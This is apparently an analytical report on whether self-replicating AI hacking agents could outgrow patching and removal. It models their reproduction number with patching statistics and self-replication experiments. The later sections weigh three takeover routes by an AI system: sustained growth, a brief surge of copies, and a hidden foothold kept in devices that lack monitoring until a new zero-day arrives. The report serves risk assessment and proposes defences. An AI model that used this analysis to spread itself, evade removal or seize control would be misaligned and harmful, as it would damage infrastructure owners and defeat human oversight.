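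Patching can't prevent attacks that start before a patch exists, but it can limit how long they last. Defenders have been getting slower at patching. SecurityWeek (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to full patching rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations patched 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch.

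Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Mandiant's figure is 32%, but exploits had already been the most common way in for six years in its own cases. Verizon's press release emphasises that AI lets attackers exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. Its researchers mostly blame organisations for falling further behind on patches, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though they expect new AI models to make the problem worse. Their data run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate Mythos and the flood of reports that followed.

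*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail about the overload. Abbasi's company, Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Each record covers one "instance", which here means one known exploited flaw on one machine.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 296 million | 527 million |
| Still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue | 27% | 35% |
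| Closed by day 28 | about 216 million | about 343 million |
| Open at day 28 | about 80 million | about 184 million |

In 2025, defenders closed nearly 60% more instances within 28 days, but the number of instances grew by 78%. The median time between detecting and closing an instance stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it measures full patching, which one forgotten server can delay for months. About 9% of instances, or 47 million, seem unlikely ever to be closed under current practices.

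Abbasi concludes that manual work has reached its limit and that companies need automated repair, which his employer has an interest in selling. His figures show that defenders increased their output considerably but that their workload grew faster, before AI-assisted searches had added much to it. By May 2026, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, according to Anthropic.

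An attack can still spread after most of its targets are patched. In the earlier example, Code Red had a reproduction number of 18 if each infected machine ran for ten hours. For a worm that picks addresses at random, patching a share of the targets cuts that number by the same share. The number would be 6.3 with 35% of the targets still open and 1.6 with 9% open, so the worm would still spread, though more slowly and to fewer machines.

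### Organisations that patch slowly

When software makers get better at finding flaws, only the organisations that install the patches benefit. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this leaves out most companies. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, which invest heavily in security and can quickly adopt new methods, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software and have few security staff. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

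Murphy and Stone think it was partly rational for companies to neglect patching. Because of the "attacker scarcity" that Irregular describes, a company could usually skip patches without being breached, and if it was breached, it didn't have to pay for much of the harm to its customers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this situation by making each attack cheaper and by letting attackers build exploits sooner after a flaw becomes known. A company that catches up with today's best defenders may then still patch too slowly.

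They accept Garfinkel and Dafoe's result but object to applying it to companies that won't increase their own effort. To see why this matters, suppose that in the example with 100 flaws, the software maker and the attacker search equally hard, and the maker immediately issues a patch for every flaw it finds. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can use against each of three customers.

| Effort on each side (x) | Customer installs every patch at once | Customer installs half | Customer installs none |
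|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 25 | 37 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 50 | 95 |

At low effort the three customers are almost equally exposed, because the maker finds few flaws and there are few patches to install. At high effort the careful customer is safer than at the start, while the one that installs half the patches is more than five times as exposed. OD-scaling disappears for the slower customers, whose exposure only rises as both sides search harder. The table may understate their exposure, since the attacker could also learn about flaws from the patches.

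More usable flaws don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks, because an attacker with 50 ways into one system still has only one victim. Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled people limited attacks more than a shortage of vulnerable targets did. If they are right, AI removes the main limit. If the shortage of money mules or worthwhile victims matters more, those who patch slowly will be less secure but won't necessarily suffer many more attacks.

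Some of them can also start patching quickly without hiring anyone. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that people who use Apple's devices, or companies that run their services on Google's systems, benefit from those firms' spending on security. A small business that keeps its email and accounts on such services has few patches to install itself. This doesn't help a company with software it wrote for itself 15 years ago, since nobody else maintains that code and the employee who understood it may have left.

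## When would growth outrun the limits on it?

An attack keeps growing only while its reproduction number R, the number of machines that each captured machine goes on to capture, is above 1. For an AI system that spreads by hacking, four quantities determine R:

R = a × s × f × D

Here a is the number of attempts each captured machine makes per day, s is the chance that an attempt on a suitable target succeeds, f is the share of targets that are suitable, and D is the average number of days before removal. A target is suitable if the attacker can reach it, it has a flaw the attacker can exploit, and its hardware can run the model.

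### Worked cases

The first four rows below use figures from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Its replications took 30 to 60 minutes, so one attempt an hour is a reasonable pace. Palisade measured the success rates, which are 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for third-round copies of Qwen. The paper cites the detection time of ten days.

| Attempts per day | Success on a suitable target | Days before removal | R | Suitable share needed for growth |
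|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 81% | 10 | 194 × f | 0.5% |
| 24 | 6% | 10 | 14 × f | 7% |
| 24 | 81% | 1 | 19 × f | 5% |
| 24 | 6% | 1 | 1.4 × f | 69% |
| 1 | 30% | 10 | 3 × f | 33% |

The last row is closer to the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, whose copies each made roughly one attempt a day. The worm captured its target in 34% of attempts (the published 44% weights every machine equally). It started a copy on 88% of the machines it captured, so about 30% of attempts produced a new copy. Its copies could use a model running elsewhere, so not all suitable targets needed GPUs.

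These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. The share of targets needed for growth ranges from one in 200 to more than two in three, depending on the inputs.

R determines whether an attack grows, but not how fast. If a copy is equally likely to be removed on any day, the growth rate per day is asf − 1/D. With the inputs in the first row, the number of copies doubles about every six weeks if 0.6% of targets are suitable, every seven days if 1% are, and every 19 hours if 5% are. Defenders would have months to react to an attack just above the threshold.

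An attack might also die out by chance while it is still small. Under the same assumption, the probability of this is 1/R for an attack that starts with one copy. At a suitable share of 1%, R is 1.9 and the probability is about 51%. With ten copies at the start, it falls to about 0.1%, so chance protects defenders only against attacks that start with very few copies.

### How well are the inputs known?

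The least certain input is the suitable share, which Palisade didn't estimate. If 10% of reachable machines have a usable flaw and 1% have the right hardware, and the two are unrelated, the suitable share is 0.1%. Even the most favourable row of the table then gives an R of 0.19. If the attacker instead targets software that data scientists use, and half the machines running it have GPUs, the suitable share would be 5% and R would be 9.7.

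The formula also assumes that attempts on unsuitable targets take as long as attempts on suitable ones. If the attacker could rule out an unsuitable target in one minute, the threshold in the first row would fall from 0.5% to less than 0.01%, or about one target in 11,600. A quick way to recognise suitable targets would therefore help the attacker far more than a higher success rate. Neither experiment tested this, because all the targets were suitable.

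The success rates come from easy, undefended targets. The 81% rate applies to a growing population only if later copies are as good as Opus.

The estimate of ten days before removal is a median for human intruders, and Mandiant's figure for 2025 is 14 days. Defenders might find an AI system sooner if it moves very large files, but it could also stay for some time after they find it.

A projected reproduction number can depend heavily on the recovery rate. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to another, measured how often the instructions spread, but the researchers chose the recovery rate. Assuming that 5% of infected agents recover in each cycle, it projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32. The same formula would give 1.6 to 2.4 if 50% recovered.

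### What happens as the attack grows?

All four inputs can fall during an attack. The attacker captures the easiest machines first, so s falls. Owners install patches and the attacker uses up suitable targets, so f falls. Defenders learn what to look for, which shortens D. If many copies share a few GPUs, each copy makes fewer attempts, which lowers a.

Several moderate changes can together stop an attack that none of them would stop alone, because the inputs are multiplied together. The example below starts with 24 attempts a day, an 81% success rate, 2% of targets being suitable, and ten days before removal.

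| Change | R |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| Success falls to 40% | 1.9 |
| Suitable share falls to 1% | 1.9 |
| Removal takes three days | 1.2 |
| All three changes | 0.3 |

Any two of these changes are enough to push R below 1, and none of them would appear in a measurement from the first days of an attack.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured a decline of this kind in another experiment with instructions that spread between AI agents. R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained, and total infections rose roughly linearly. The spread was very uneven: among agents infected by the thirtieth time step, 43% infected no others, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the later infections. The experiment involved no hacking, so its value of R isn't an estimate for hacking. But copies of a worm could easily be just as unequal, since one might land on a GPU server full of passwords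 and another on a printer. Defenders who found the most productive copies early would then reduce R much more than if they cleaned up the same number of machines at random.

### What could push the other way?

Better models raise the success rate, but it can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 6% to 81% multiplies R by 13.5, while raising it from 81% to 100% increases R by less than a quarter. Once the rate is close to 100%, a better model helps mainly by exploiting machines that earlier models couldn't, which raises f, or by avoiding notice, which raises D. Smaller models also raise f, because more machines can run them. Palisade expects the set of possible targets to grow as capable models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

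The Toronto design also loosens the hardware requirement by letting weak machines send their queries to a GPU elsewhere. If one GPU serves 20 copies, up to 20 times as many targets become suitable, but each copy may get only a twentieth of the model's time. These effects cancel when the model is the bottleneck. Sharing a GPU helps if it would otherwise sit idle, for example while a copy waits for a slow network scan.

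Copies can also make one another more effective. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, each copy reserved a target before attacking it, so that no two copies worked on the same machine, and the copies put stolen passwords in a shared store. Reserving targets keeps each attempt from losing value as the number of copies grows. Sharing passwords does more, because it can let any copy log in to a machine that would otherwise be hard to break into.

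Crawley and Tanaka show how this kind of cooperation could create a critical population size. In the illustration described earlier, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% for R to reach 1. The population at which they reach 20% is

N = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/β)

where β measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. They set β at 0.035, which means that doubling the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The critical population is then about 463. Below that number the population shrinks, and above it the population grows, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who studied how goldfish survive longer in groups.

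The figure of 463 is sensitive to β. Doubling β lowers it to about 86, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. Nobody has measured β for agents trying to add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. They want developers to increase populations gradually in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes, because a safe result with 16 agents may not hold for 1,000.

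Crawley and Tanaka's model also assumes that the fraction of agents lost per round stays constant and that targets never become scarce. If each success adds one agent per existing agent, and the fraction lost rises by at least 2.2 percentage points with each doubling of the population, the population never reaches a size at which it can grow. Larger groups would still be more capable, but they would lose members slightly faster than they gained them. Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model to let losses vary with population, which could reverse their main result.

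If growth is fast, an attack needs R above 1 only briefly. Suppose a new zero-day raises the suitable share from 0.1% to 5% for one week. With the other inputs from the first row, one copy becomes about 450 before patches bring the share back down. The population then halves roughly every nine days, so some copies would remain for months and could exploit the next zero-day.

### Will attackers or defenders gain more?

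In their essay on Schneier on Security, Adkins, Evron and Schneier expect attackers to gain sharply because AI improves so many parts of an attack. They argue that an AI agent is useful if it excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expect agents eventually to excel in all four. They also think defenders are losing the time they have always relied on between the announcement of a flaw and its use by attackers. In the growth condition, speed raises a, scope raises f, and sophistication raises s and D. Scale, meaning the number of copies running, doesn't change R unless the copies help one another.

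Evidence from 2025 supports the claim that AI makes hacking faster. In a US government competition, AI systems from seven teams found a total of 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. A criminal also used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. These examples show that AI can find flaws and automate break-ins, but they don't show that the number of compromised machines can grow by itself.

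The same essay describes four overlapping phases in which defence could catch up. AI would first help researchers find flaws, and companies would then make such searches routine. Later, AI would repair software before its release, and finally organisations would patch their own systems without waiting for the software's maker. The final phase would reduce f the most, since it would reach old programs that nobody else maintains. But an organisation that patches somebody else's software may break it, and it's unclear who would be responsible.

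Lohn's work gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. R rises only in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas Lohn shows that adding independent defences reduces the success rate exponentially. If R is 10 and every target adds three defences that each fail 43% of the time, R falls to 0.8. An attacker would have to make about 12.6 times as many attempts to bring R back to 10. But if half the targets add no defences, R falls only to about 5.4, because the worm can still spread through those targets.

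The Golden Gate Institute expects economic factors to dampen growth. When AI automates one step of an attack, other steps, such as finding new victims or laundering money, become the bottleneck. A security expert it consulted said ransomware gangs rush to use a cheap new exploit and have "used up" the vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. This matches a fall in f. The institute expects AI to have the most effect if it relieves all the bottlenecks together, or if it improves each attack instead of just increasing their number.

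Some of these bottlenecks apply only to criminals who want money. An AI system that captures machines to run more copies of itself doesn't need a money mule or a victim who will pay. It still needs suitable targets and has to avoid removal. The institute's argument therefore applies less strongly to self-spreading AI than to AI-assisted crime, though experience with ransomware shows that targets can run out quickly.

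The institute also argues that the period before defences adapt could be dangerous. Defenders have to test a new tool carefully, because a mistake can do as much damage as an attack. The institute imagines a retailer whose AI security system works well for ten months, then mistakes the Cyber Monday rush for an attack and blocks millions of customers. Attackers can try something and discard it if it fails. The fastest attackers can also target the slowest defenders. The institute concludes that rapid change generally favours attackers until conditions stabilise, and warns that they may not. Garfinkel and Dafoe's OD-scaling also suggests a dangerous transition, because investment by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later.

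How long such a transition lasts depends on two speeds. Suppose advances in AI double R every T months, and defenders fully offset each advance L months after it appears. R is then

2^(L/T)

times as high as it would be if defenders kept up. If T is 6 and L is 12, R is four times as high. An attack that would have an R of 0.5 against up-to-date defences has an R of 2 for as long as AI keeps improving at that pace. The transition ends only if progress slows or defenders get faster. Cutting their delay from 12 months to 3 would bring R down to 0.7.

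The disagreement seems deepest here. People who expect dampening mostly describe the balance between attack and defence once technology stops changing, while people who fear a transition describe what happens during the change. The slow patching in 2025 and 2026 suggests that L is long for many organisations. No one has measured T, because no one has measured R for an AI attack on real, defended networks. In his review of arguments about AI and cyber conflict, Lohn says that asking how AI shifts the balance is more useful than deciding which side it favours overall.

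### What does a takeover argument need?

An argument that an AI system could seize power through hacking could rely on sustained growth, a brief surge before defenders respond, or a small hidden foothold, so it doesn't necessarily depend on R staying above 1.

The growth condition is hardest to meet when growth has to be sustained. Going from one copy to a million takes 20 doublings. If each copy makes 24 attempts a day, succeeds against 81% of suitable targets and runs for ten days before removal, this takes about 16 days when 5% of targets are suitable and 146 days when 1% are. R has to stay above 1 throughout, even as the attack becomes impossible to overlook, and there must be a million suitable machines to capture. Removing that many copies would be very hard, because each one could start the growth again.

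A surge can succeed even when R is far below 1 if the attacker starts with many copies. Suppose 10,000 copies each make one attempt an hour for two days, about as long as OpenAI's agents had inside Hugging Face, and 1% of attempts succeed. The copies would capture 4,800 machines even if none of those machines joined the attack. If captured machines do join and R is 0.5, the attack captures 10,000 machines in total before it dies out.

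*GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes a scenario of this kind. An AI system runs thousands of copies, which do the equivalent of 50 years of thinking in a week and find a large number of zero-days. It then disrupts power grids, communications and defence systems before people can stop it. The copies exist before the attack begins, so the scenario requires parallel work but no growth through hacking. It also assumes that those 50 years of thinking are productive, but thousands of copies thinking for a week can't do work that requires decades of sequential steps, and copies that search the same software will find many of the same flaws.

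For growth to outrun the limits on it, break-ins must also give the AI control over something important. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) that breaking into a network is cheap, but achieving a particular physical effect is difficult and expensive. Her main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers spent much of the money learning how the plant worked, and engineers often keep such knowledge in their heads.

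Slayton's argument is strong against a plan to operate the world's infrastructure, but weaker against a plan to break it. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage without relying on detailed knowledge of its victims' businesses. But an AI system that tried to take over by shutting down the power grid would endanger its own data centres, and it would still need a way to stop people from repairing the damage and switching it off.

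Maintaining a hidden foothold takes the least growth, because the number of copies stays steady if each one replaces itself just once before removal (an R of about 1). Suppose a copy lasts 122 days on average, which is Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions, 1% of targets are suitable, and 81% of attempts on those succeed. Each copy then needs to make only about one attempt a day. If ten copies on unrelated networks each have an even chance of discovery within four months, the chance that defenders find all ten in that time is about one in a thousand. The chance is higher if one copy contains clues that lead defenders to the others.

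A hacking AI system faces a trade-off between staying hidden and running a capable model. According to Mandiant (2026), intruders who go unnoticed for a long time often hide in "edge devices" (such as the equipment that connects an office to the internet), which usually lack standard monitoring. These devices can't run a capable model. An AI system could use one as a way back into a network, but it would have to run on other hardware, whose owner or host might notice it.

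| | Sustained growth | Brief surge | Hidden foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies needed at the start | One, with luck | Thousands | A few |
| R needed | Above 1 for many doublings | Can be below 1 | About 1 |
| Hardest requirement | Enough suitable targets as defenders respond | Lasting control before the response | Staying hidden where a model can run |
| Most useful defences | Patching and quick removal | Limits on large groups of agents, fast shutdown and backups | Searches for quiet intruders |

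A foothold could also be the start of a surge. Copies that only have to avoid discovery can wait for a new zero-day or a better model, and a defender who sees no growth may wrongly conclude that the attack has failed. But waiting doesn't supply the thousands of copies that a surge requires. The AI system would have to get them from its developer's data centre, rent machines to run them, or capture enough machines during the short time when R is high.
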